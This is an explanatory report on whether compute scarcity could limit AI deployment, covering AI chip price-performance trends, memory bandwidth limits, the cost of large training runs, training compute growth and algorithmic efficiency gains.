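# Will Compute Scarcity Limit AI Deployment Even as Computation Gets Cheaper?

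## What it means for compute to be scarce

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. It comes from specialised chips, thousands of which work together in data centres, and it gets cheaper every year. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the chip performance the average dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023.

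The companies that buy the most chips say they cannot get enough of them. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* that Google capped Meta's use of its Gemini models in 2026 because demand exceeded capacity. OpenAI's finance chief spoke that year of shelving projects for lack of computing resources, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*.

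One possible cause of scarcity is that developing new models will use up the gains from better hardware and leave too little compute for deploying AI. The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which is far faster than chips get cheaper. Whether this explanation is right depends on the units used and on what "scarce" means.

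### Counting computation

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. Engineers measure the size of a job in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), just as they would measure water in litres and its flow in litres per second. "Compute" can mean either the quantity or the rate, and people also use it for the chips themselves or for the whole stack of hardware and software, as AI Now Institute's *What is "compute", and why does it matter?* pointed out in 2023. The quantity and the rate are what matter for questions of supply.

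Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word by OpenAI's rule of thumb. A model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and the ones it uses to process a given token are called active. Each active parameter adds one multiplication and one addition, so processing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, plus some further arithmetic that relates the token to the text before it.

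Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with 32 billion active parameters. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, each token takes 64 billion FLOP. The rack's peak speed is 720 million billion FLOP/s when it calculates with 4-bit numbers, which suggests it could process about 11 million tokens a second. After fitting its calculation to measured runs, Epoch AI arrived at 400,000 output tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Counting the input as well, that is 3.6 million tokens a second, about a third of the simple estimate. Part of the gap comes from extra arithmetic that the 2-FLOP rule leaves out. Much of the rest comes from utilisation, the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s that a real workload achieves, which drops whenever the arithmetic units wait for data from memory.

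Training is the computation that produces a model. It includes pretraining, where the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and later stages such as reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Inference is the computation that runs the trained model, and it recurs with every use. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the policy researcher Lennart Heim says that if ten times more people use AI ten times more heavily, inference needs close to a hundred times the compute.

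Some inference doesn't serve customers, because developers also run models in-house to test ideas and help build the next model. Heim therefore thinks "R&D compute versus serving compute" is a better division than training versus inference. That seems right when the question is how much work AI does in the wider economy.

Chips differ too much for a simple count to be useful. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, named after the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. An H100 performs about 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second at its peak. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments, converts chip counts to H100e by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

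A tally in H100e measures specifications on paper and leaves out memory and the links between chips, both of which matter a good deal for inference. Using a broader index, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew nearly twice as much over a year as the 8-bit count did. An H100e tally can therefore understate how fast useful capacity is growing.

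### Finite, expensive or binding

The AI Now Institute described compute as scarce in 2023, and the word is still used. It can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The weakest claim about compute scarcity is that compute is finite. Chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Nobody disputes that the supply is finite, but little follows from it, since the same is true of every manufactured good.

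A stronger claim is that compute sells for more than it costs to supply. Suppose an hour on a chip costs $2 to provide, counting the hardware, the building, the electricity and a normal return for the investor, and rents for $3. The extra dollar is a scarcity rent. In many industries new suppliers would compete it away, but a new chip factory takes two to four years to build, so the rent can last. It need not last forever or apply to everyone. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh 2026) describes how chip rental prices had fallen from their peaks by late November 2026, and The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports a surplus at some firms.

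Compute can also be scarce without its price rising, because companies can limit usage instead of charging more. In Scientific American, Heim suggests that AI companies have so far preferred usage limits.

The most important claim for AI deployment is that compute is the binding constraint on AI work, meaning that more compute would increase that work even if the other limits stayed the same. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, applies the term to chip production, which it calls a binding constraint on "the pace of the AI compute buildout". That may well be true, but it is a claim about how fast companies can add computing capacity, and it doesn't establish how much more work AI would do with that capacity.

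Suppose an insurer has 1,000 hours of claims work a day, of which its AI model can reliably do 200. Managers have so far reorganised only 100 of those hours around the model, so AI does only those 100. The insurer rents enough chips for 500. Its compute is finite and may be very expensive, but doubling the number of chips would add no AI work. Adoption is the binding constraint, and reliability would become the constraint once managers had reorganised the other 100 hours.

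If the insurer then gets a better model that can do 900 of the hours, and its managers learn to use it, AI work rises to 500 hours and stops there because the chips are fully used. Compute has become the binding constraint because the model and the managers' skill in using it improved while the number of chips stayed the same. This is one reason shortages can get worse during rapid progress.

In practice, the limits interact. Extra compute can make a model somewhat more reliable by letting it reason for longer or attempt a task several times and keep the best result. Compute used for training this year makes next year's models more capable. But more inference does not help with some tasks. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* noted in October 2025 that humans could do many tasks that AIs could not do "regardless of how much inference compute they use".

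That set of tasks has since shrunk but not vanished. Epoch AI's publications list, *Our latest work*, includes a November 2026 trial of six models, among them Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. Epoch is only one employer, its work is demanding, and a model that falls short of an employee can still do a lot of useful things. But the result is some evidence that ability or reliability limits AI use before compute does in at least part of the economy.

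High chip rents also do not prove that scarce compute is limiting deployment. If developers are bidding against each other for chips to train on, rents can soar while every additional chip goes into training and the amount of AI work done for customers this year barely changes. Even when scarcity does limit deployment, it does not shut everyone out. Epoch AI expects a crunch to raise the price of tokens from the largest models, so that those models go to the most valuable uses, such as coding, while everyday users move to smaller, cheaper ones.

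### An identity for AI labour

Call the work that AI does AI labour, and measure it by the time that humans would need for the same tasks. Then, for work that models are able to do and that people want done, the amount that a stock of chips can supply is:

> AI labour = (stock of compute × share used for deployment × utilisation) ÷ compute per human-equivalent hour of work

Dividing the FLOP that chips actually carry out for users in an hour by the FLOP needed to do what a person does in an hour gives the hours of human work done per hour. This equals the number of people who would have to be working at that moment to match the machines.

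*Compute as People*, a post by the blogger caseymilkweed, uses the prices of AI services and the cost of running chips to estimate that an H100 does about one hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models can already solve. That half-hour already accounts for utilisation. Nvidia's chips at the end of 2024 were equivalent to about 4 million H100s. If all of them had run only inference, they would have supplied 8 million hours of work per hour, compared with roughly a billion human knowledge workers. If half had been used for training, the figure would have been 4 million.

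Epoch AI made a fuller calculation for OpenAI in 2025. It estimated that the company had about 1.1 million H100e, with 44% of that running models at between 5% and 30% utilisation, which gives about 10^25 FLOP a day. A GPT-5 token took perhaps 100 to 600 billion FLOP, and an hour's worth of human software work took between 100,000 and a million tokens. An hour of work therefore took between 10^16 and 6 × 10^17 FLOP, a sixtyfold range. After also drawing on usage statistics and the speed of human thought, Epoch AI arrived at 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

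That interval is too wide to be much use as a forecast, but it shows that analysts know far less about the compute behind an hour of useful work than about the number of chips, which they can estimate to within a factor of two or so. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise identifies the number of tokens per unit of economically useful work as the less measured variable.

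Cheaper hardware affects AI labour only through the stock of compute, which also depends on how much companies spend on chips. The compute that companies add in a year equals their spending on chips multiplied by price-performance, the FLOP/s that a dollar buys. If price-performance improves by 50% and spending doubles, they add three times as much compute as the year before. If price-performance improves by 50% but spending halves, they add 25% less. So AI labour can grow rapidly, stop growing or shrink while chips get steadily cheaper.

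### The hypothesis

More precisely, the worry is that training demand will grow faster than hardware gets cheaper, leaving too little compute for deployment. One version appears in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), which introduces an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel as covering a shift "from inference to training" as AI comes closer to improving itself.

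As it stands, the hypothesis contains a gap. Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year while a dollar buys 1.49 times as much. The bill for training then has to grow about 3.4-fold a year. That is a striking fact about budgets, but it does not reveal how many chips are left over for users. For that, the comparison has to be between training demand and the stock of compute, and the stock grows with spending as well as with price-performance. (The fivefold figure also describes individual training runs, and a developer's research takes much more than one run.)

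In another hypothetical case, training uses 20 of 100 units of compute and deployment uses the other 80. Each year, the total stock of compute triples and training demand grows fivefold.

| Year | Stock | Training | Left for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 900 | 500 | 400 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 2,500 | 200 |
| 4 | 8,100 | 12,500 | impossible |

Deployment grows fivefold in two years, even as its share of the compute stock falls, and then it halves. By year 4, training would need more compute than exists, so training's growth must slow before then. This kind of squeeze can go unnoticed for years because deployment is still growing, but it can't continue indefinitely.

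Who holds the compute also matters. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. While their share remains that low, they can expand training faster than the world adds chips by taking a larger share of the total, without cutting what they offer their own customers.

A fair measure of compute scarcity is the amount of work that goes undone for lack of chips, counting only work that models could do and that customers would pay the full cost of supplying. By that measure, compute could limit deployment even while AI labour grows quickly.

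For the hypothesis to hold, the stock of compute must grow more slowly than training demand, which means that chip factories, electricity or investors' willingness to keep funding it must limit the buildout. Slower improvement in price-performance would not be enough if higher spending made up the difference.

The share of compute used for deployment must fall and keep falling. Developers would have to keep assigning chips to training even when paying customers wanted those chips, and accept the opportunity cost (the value of the best alternative use they give up).

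For compute to be scarce, higher utilisation must not make up the shortfall. It could do so for a while, because a developer that achieves 25% of peak speed has room for up to a fourfold gain, but the developer can make that gain only once.

The hypothesis holds only if the compute needed for a human-equivalent hour of work doesn't fall too fast. Better algorithms reduce it, while larger models and longer reasoning increase it. If deployed compute halved but each hour of work needed only a quarter as much compute as before, AI labour would double and the hypothesis would fail, even if training took most of the chips.

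Compute must also be the binding constraint on deployment. Models must be capable and reliable enough, and organisations ready enough to use them, that additional chips would do work somebody wants done.

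## How fast the price of computation is falling

Epoch AI estimates that price-performance, the computing power a dollar buys, grows by 49% a year. At that rate, the same computing power costs about a third less each year. Other estimates of the growth are as low as 26%. The estimates differ mostly because analysts measure different things, but the differences matter because growth compounds. Over five years, growth of 30% a year multiplies what a dollar buys by 3.7, while growth of 49% multiplies it by 7.3.

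### Measuring speed and price

A chip's speed and its price are both harder to pin down than they sound.

A chip's speed depends on the number format it uses. Chips can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and halving the length usually doubles the speed but makes the number less exact. Part of the improvement from an old chip's 16-bit speed to a new chip's 4-bit speed therefore comes from less exact arithmetic. Nvidia has advertised a thousandfold gain in eight years, from its P100 chip of 2016 to its B200 of 2024. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, object that this compares the P100's 16-bit speed with the B200's 4-bit speed. The B200 figure also assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles a chip's speed only if at least two of every four numbers are zero. Shorter numbers and sparsity together account for a factor of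 about eight in the advertised gain.

Most estimates use peak speeds and ignore utilisation, which Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) put at between 20% and 70% in training. Utilisation varies with software and with the job, and differences between chips can affect the trend. Nvidia cites an April 2026 benchmark in which a B200 produced about 4.5 times as many tokens per dollar as an H100, although its peak performance per dollar is less than twice as high. The two chips ran different software, so the benchmark does not isolate the effect of hardware.

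Prices are even harder to establish, because Nvidia rarely publishes list prices for its best chips and large buyers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues left about a third of their chips out of the price analysis because they could not find prices for them. Epoch AI infers prices from press reports, analysts' estimates and company statements. In one such statement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. In early 2024, analysts' estimates for an H100 ranged from $25,000 to $40,000.

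The price also depends on whether it covers the whole server or only the chips. By one estimate, a complete server with eight H100s costs 38% more than the eight chips alone. An older Epoch AI method divided the price of a whole server by eight, while the 2026 estimate counts only the chips.

The estimates also depend on whether they are adjusted for inflation. The team behind Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* debated how to adjust, because nobody publishes a price index for AI equipment as a whole. It chose US consumer prices, which reflect what else the money could have bought. Epoch AI's 49% figure is also adjusted for consumer prices, and it falls to 45% without the adjustment. The 45% figure is the right one to combine with company budgets that are not adjusted for inflation.

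### The 2026 estimate

For its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon, and estimated how many of each their makers sold in every quarter from 2023 to 2025. It then calculated:

> performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

Performance here means peak operations per second times the number of bits in each number. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones, and both come to about 15.8 quadrillion bit-operations a second. So switching to shorter numbers normally doesn't, by itself, raise a chip's measured performance.

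The formula weights each chip by how much buyers spend on it. If they spend $3 billion on a chip that offers one unit of performance per dollar and $1 billion on a chip that offers five, the average is two. This average is a better guide to the growth of computing capacity than the performance per dollar of the best chip on the market. Google's TPU v6e offers up to 3.6 trillion bit-operations a second per dollar, but the average across all purchases at the end of 2025 was 1.4 trillion, because buyers spent most of their money on Nvidia chips.

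At the start of 2023 the average was 0.56 trillion. Based on a trend line through the twelve quarters, it grew 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years.

Growth in performance per dollar was very uneven. It was only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, because buyers were mostly purchasing the same H100s at slightly lower prices. After Nvidia's Blackwell generation arrived, average performance per dollar grew at close to 100% a year. Blackwell chips made up about 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79% a year later. Chips bought in 2025 delivered 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, which had delivered only 23% more than those bought in 2023.

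Three years of data with one big jump are weak evidence of a trend. Performance per dollar grew by about 40% a year from the first quarter to the last, and the fitted line is steeper than that because the flat stretch came early and the jump came late. The 90% interval reflects how the twelve quarters scatter around the line, not the uncertainty about whether the next generation will bring a jump as large.

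Number formats also affect this estimate, even after the correction for length. The GB300, a late Blackwell chip that took more than half of all spending at the end of 2025, is unusually fast at 4-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the closely related B300 is about 3.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, when the usual gain is twofold. Epoch AI's estimate evidently uses the 4-bit speed, so that a dollar spent on a GB300 in 2025 buys 2.3 times as much computation as one spent on an H100. But Epoch AI's sales data use 8-bit speed, and there the B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, the same as the cheaper B200. On that basis, a dollar spent on a GB300 buys only about 1.5 times as much as one spent on an H100. Making this one change lowers the overall trend from 49% to about 40% a year.

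How much a company benefits from the GB300 depends on the number format it uses. A company that serves a model in 4-bit numbers gets the full benefit. Developers often train with longer numbers to protect accuracy, which reduces the benefit.

The improvement is easier to see over a longer period. After adjusting for inflation, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as a P100 did at its launch in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well. Performance per dollar has therefore risen about 37-fold, or roughly 49% a year over nine years. If we count only the GB300's 8-bit speed, the growth is nearer 42% a year.

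Epoch AI acknowledges other limits. It counts chips sold, some of which may not yet be in a data centre. It lowers its price estimate for the H100 from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025 but uses a single price for every other chip, so it misses later discounts on those. The prices of Google's and Amazon's chips are also not comparable with Nvidia's.

### Chip makers' margins

Nvidia sells its chips for far more than they cost to make. Nvidia (2025) reported a gross margin of 73.4% for the quarter that ended in October 2025. At that margin, a product that costs $1,000 to make sells for about $3,760. If competition pushed the margin down to 50%, it would sell for $2,000, and performance per dollar would rise by 88% without any change to the chip. That gain would equal more than a year and a half of growth at the recent rate, but it could happen only once.

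In a shortage, chip makers can also raise their margins, leaving customers with little of the benefit from progress in design and manufacturing. So price-performance depends partly on scarcity, and improving it might also relieve scarcity. But changing margins probably don't explain the Blackwell jump, since Nvidia's margin was 74.6% a year earlier.

Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay other companies to help develop and produce them. Epoch AI counts these payments, which are close to the cost of procurement, and leaves out any markup that Google or Amazon would charge an outside customer. This makes their chips look like better value. By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e buys 3.3 times as much performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB200.

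Most of that gap disappears if the comparison uses manufacturing costs. Epoch AI estimates that a TPU v6e costs $1,600 to $1,900 to make and that Google pays about $4,100 for it. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make, while buyers pay around $37,000 for the version that Nvidia usually sells. Per H100-equivalent, Google's chip costs about $1,900 to make and Nvidia's about $2,500, so the TPU is still about a quarter cheaper.

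Nvidia spends some of its margin on research and software, and Google also has to fund its own chip design. Still, a company with good chips of its own can add computing capacity for much less than the market average, at least until it reaches production limits.

### Earlier and rival estimates

The 49% figure is higher than most earlier estimates. In 2022, Epoch AI studied 470 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, released from 2006 to 2021. Using 32-bit speeds, it found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across all of them. The doubling time was 2.07 years (95% interval 1.54 to 3.13) for the 26 GPUs that researchers commonly used for machine learning, and 2.95 years for the GPUs that offered the best value in each month.

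The analysts preferred a round figure of 2.5 years. They suspected that machine-learning GPUs seemed to improve faster partly because researchers had been moving to better hardware, which is a good reason to be cautious about inferring the pace of technology from those GPUs. But the move to better chips still adds to the supply of compute, because the average dollar buys more of it.

| Estimate | Chips | Growth per year | Doubling time |
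|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Best-value GPUs each month | 26% | 2.95 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | All GPUs in the study | 33% | 2.46 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | GPUs used for machine learning | 40% | 2.07 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Chips sold, by spending | 49% | 1.7 years |

Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (2024), also from Epoch AI, came in between. Del Sozzo and colleagues think its figure is too low because it gives too much weight to chips that few AI developers use. Their own study covers 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025. The 16-bit speed of these chips grew by 62% a year while their release prices rose by about 15%, so speed per dollar grew by 41% a year, or 50% with sparsity.

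The studies also differ in how they treat tensor cores, the parts of a chip that specialise in the matrix arithmetic of AI. Epoch AI's earlier work tracked tensor cores and general-purpose cores separately. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine them into one series, arguing that the two kinds compete for the same space on the chip. The combined series captures the jump in speed when Nvidia introduced tensor cores in 2017, but a similar jump may not happen again.

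They also discuss work by Baily and colleagues, who found that the price of a unit of computing speed fell by about 24% a year. At that rate, a dollar buys 32% more computing speed each year, which is close to Rahman's estimate. Baily and colleagues included laptop and desktop chips and left out tensor cores.

About 40% a year seems a reasonable guess for the chips that AI companies buy. The full 49% applies if developers can make good use of the GB300's 4-bit speed and the next generation brings another jump like Blackwell's.

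### Memory lags behind arithmetic

All these figures are about arithmetic, but a chip also has to fetch the numbers it works on. Its memory size determines how much of a model it can hold, and its memory bandwidth is how fast it can move data between that memory and its processors.

Memory size and bandwidth have improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. In Epoch AI's 2023 report, arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory size and bandwidth doubled about every four years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a wider gap, with 16-bit arithmetic speed doubling every 1.43 years and memory size and bandwidth doubling about every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Per dollar, arithmetic speed improved by 41% a year, memory size by 9%, and bandwidth by 8%, a rate at which doubling takes about nine years.

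Suppose a model stores its parameters as 16-bit numbers. Each parameter takes up two bytes and needs about two operations per token, so a chip that processes one token at a time does about one operation for every byte it reads. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes and do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 295 operations per byte. To use all of its computing capacity, it has to process about 295 tokens each time it reads through the parameters. For the A100, the previous generation, the figures in Nvidia's H100 white paper imply about 200 tokens.

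Memory speed is less of a problem in training, which processes many tokens at once. A model writes an answer one token at a time, so the operator has to serve many users together to use the chip fully. Each user's text also takes up memory, which limits how many users fit. A new chip with twice the arithmetic speed but only slightly faster memory may therefore produce few extra tokens.

Developers can partly get around this by using shorter numbers, since a 4-bit parameter takes a quarter of the space of a 16-bit one and a quarter of the time to fetch. Whole systems can also improve faster than single chips, which may be why Li's broader index of inference capacity grew faster than the count of 8-bit operations. But the price of arithmetic is still a poor guide to the price of computation for work that depends on memory.

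### What 10^26 FLOP costs

Price-performance can be converted into the cost of a job. For example, an H100 might cost $26,000 and run for four years, about 126 million seconds, at 40% utilisation. Its peak speed for 16-bit numbers is about 989 trillion FLOP/s, half the 1,979 trillion in Nvidia's specification, which assumes sparsity.

> 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 126 million seconds ≈ 5.0 × 10^22 FLOP
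>
> 5.0 × 10^22 FLOP ÷ $26,000 ≈ 1.92 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar
>
> 10^26 FLOP ÷ 1.92 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar ≈ $52 million

A large training run of 10^26 FLOP therefore uses up about $52 million worth of chips. But to finish in 100 days, the developer would need access to about 29,000 H100s, which cost around $760 million to buy. The $52 million is about 7% of that price, because the run takes up about 7% of the chips' working lives.

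The cost depends heavily on the assumed utilisation, chip lifetime and chip model. At 20% utilisation the chips cost $104 million, and at 70% they cost $30 million. Epoch AI thinks AI chips typically last between three and six years, which gives a cost of $69 million at three years and $35 million at six. With GB200s instead of H100s, and the same lifetime and utilisation, the cost would be about $30 million.

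Spreading the price evenly over four years also understates the cost of using new chips. If better chips reach the market every year, an old chip's computation loses value. Suppose price-performance improves by 49% a year and the value of an old chip's computation falls at the matching rate. The first year of use should then account for about 41% of the purchase price instead of 25%, and a run on new H100s would cost about $86 million. In a shortage, old chips may lose value more slowly.

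Even $86 million covers only the chips. Servers and networking cost extra, and the 38% premium for a complete server would raise the original $52 million to $72 million. Electricity adds less. An H100 that drew its maximum of 700 watts for four years would use about 24,500 kilowatt-hours, which at 8 cents each would cost roughly $2,000, or 8% of the chip's price. Cooling, buildings, repairs, staff, borrowing and idle chips add further costs. A company that rents its chips also pays the owner's profit. A developer usually pays for many experiments and some failed runs before it has a model to release.

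## Whether training requirements outrun cheaper hardware

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown far faster than chips have become cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, or about 10,000-fold in total. The estimate covers models that ranked among the five largest by training compute when they were released. A longer Epoch AI series, which starts in 2010 and includes other kinds of AI, shows growth of 4.4-fold a year. Most of that growth came from higher spending, and the rest came from better hardware.

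### How much of the growth cheaper chips absorb

Training compute grows fivefold a year and price-performance 1.49-fold, so the cost of training grows about 3.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49), close to the 3.5-fold growth that Epoch AI reports. To keep the cost constant, the price of computation would have to fall by 80% a year, but it falls by about a third. After three years at these rates, a training run would use 125 times as much compute, a dollar would buy 3.3 times as much, and the run would cost 38 times as much.

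The training trend starts in 2020 and the price-performance trend in 2023. Most estimates for earlier years put price-performance growth at 30% to 40% a year. At those rates the bill would grow 3.6- to 3.9-fold a year, so the choice of hardware trend makes little difference.

It matters more whether the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since 2023. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* shows that the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 came out in 2023. The data go up to July 2026, so the cost has about doubled each year. At 3.5-fold a year, it would have risen about 65-fold. If price-performance grew by 49% a year over the same period, compute would have about tripled each year. Epoch AI has cost estimates for only some models, so the true maximum may be higher. But there is reason to doubt that fivefold growth describes the last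 three years as well as the first three.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

A training run can grow by using more chips, running for longer or using faster chips. Epoch AI estimated how much each contributed from 2018 onwards.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× | about 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× | about 33% |
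| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× | about 27% |

Multiplied together, these give growth of about 3.6-fold a year, less than the 4.2-fold growth the same analysis found in training compute overall. The figures differ because Epoch AI had chip counts for some models and run lengths for others. Utilisation may also have improved by about 10% a year, but that estimate comes from only 22 models.

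The last row measures speed per chip, which differs from speed per dollar because faster chips also cost more. Unlike a larger run, a run that lasts twice as long needs no extra chips, but it keeps the same chips from other work for twice as long.

Runs can't keep getting longer at this pace. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a fixed release date, and has to settle on its chips and algorithms when the run starts. Starting earlier gives the run more time but commits the developer to worse chips and algorithms. Epoch AI assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, which makes 4.05-fold together. If the run lasts L years, what it achieves is proportional to:

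> L ÷ 4.05^L

This is highest when L is 1 ÷ ln(4.05), or about 0.71 years (8.6 months), which matches Epoch AI's estimate of the longest worthwhile run. Epoch AI expected the largest runs to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029.

The limit is soft, since by this formula a year-long run achieves only 6% less than the best possible. Faster progress in algorithms also gives developers a reason to keep runs short. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and price-performance improves 1.49-fold, the best length falls to about five and a half months.

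Since 2020, the length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year. If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, in bigger clusters or across several sites, but training would then compete more directly with other uses of the chips.

### A fixed capability needs less compute each year

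These trends describe what developers choose to spend on their largest models. But algorithmic efficiency has been improving, so reaching a fixed level of capability takes less compute than it used to, because researchers find better algorithms, better training data and better ways to combine them.

Epoch AI's calculation of run lengths used a rate of threefold a year for software progress, with a range from twofold to sixfold. A newer paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), estimates about sixfold a year. Old and new models have rarely taken the same tests, since developers abandon a benchmark once models do well on it. The paper therefore fits a statistical model that gives each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, along with a slope for how quickly scores rise with capability. Because some models took overlapping sets of tests, all the models can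 be placed on one scale. Ho and colleagues combined that scale with data on training compute to estimate how much of the progress came from more compute and how much from better software.

Prices give a rougher check. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year, partly because of cheaper hardware and competition among sellers. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models to control for competition, then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a decline of about threefold a year. But this is the cost of running models, and a small model that is cheap to run may have been expensive to train, so the agreement with the threefold figure for training may be partly luck.

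*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, posted on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives much higher estimates. It looks at how quickly later models match a capability that an earlier one has already reached. One way of averaging the data gives 60-fold a year and another gives 16-fold. Its forecast for the next year is about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

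A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used a lot of compute to make up for poor efficiency. If the first model to reach some capability was trained inefficiently, the next one looks like a huge advance in efficiency, and its developer does save compute. But a leading developer that already trains efficiently can't expect to save as much, so the lower estimates are a better guide to demand at the frontier.

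Even the lower estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change them by close to a factor of ten. It also suggests that better data may account for most of the gains. If so, some of the compute savings may be illusory, because developers can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and the compute used to produce that data isn't counted in the smaller model's total.

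Still, the effect is large at any of these rates. In the previous section's example, a 10^26 FLOP run used up about $52 million worth of H100s. The table shows what it would take to match that run's capability in later years if price-performance grows by 49% a year.

| Year | Compute, if efficiency triples yearly | Chip cost | Compute, if efficiency grows sixfold yearly | Chip cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
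| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | $52 million | 10^26 FLOP | $52 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $12 million | 1.7 × 10^25 | $5.8 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $2.6 million | 2.8 × 10^24 | $650,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $580,000 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $73,000 |

A developer that instead increased its training compute fivefold a year would be using 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP by the third year, at a chip cost of about $2 billion. It has the same hardware and algorithms as the first developer, but uses progress to get a better model rather than to save money, so its spending is not a measure of what a given capability costs.

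### Leading models that broke the trend

A developer that wants to stay at the frontier might still have to spend more every year. The record since 2023 is mixed.

Epoch AI's fivefold trend follows the largest models, which are not always the best ones. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) pointed out that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied training compute by 56 over that period. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times as much as GPT-4, but it didn't clearly beat the best models from other companies.

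GPT-5 was the first whole-numbered GPT model that probably took less compute to train than its immediate predecessor. Earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI found a better use for its compute. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much on pretraining as on post-training, the stages that follow. Around September 2024, they learned to use post-training to make models reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimated, from limited data, that this could match a model's performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result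 by spending only $20 million on pretraining and the same amount on post-training as before.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But post-training takes a lot of trial and error, and each trial costs more with a larger model. OpenAI also needed suitable training data and was under pressure to release something soon, because Anthropic's models were better at coding. So it did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. According to Epoch AI, the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was as big as a typical year of progress at the frontier, measured on the scale that Ho and colleagues developed.

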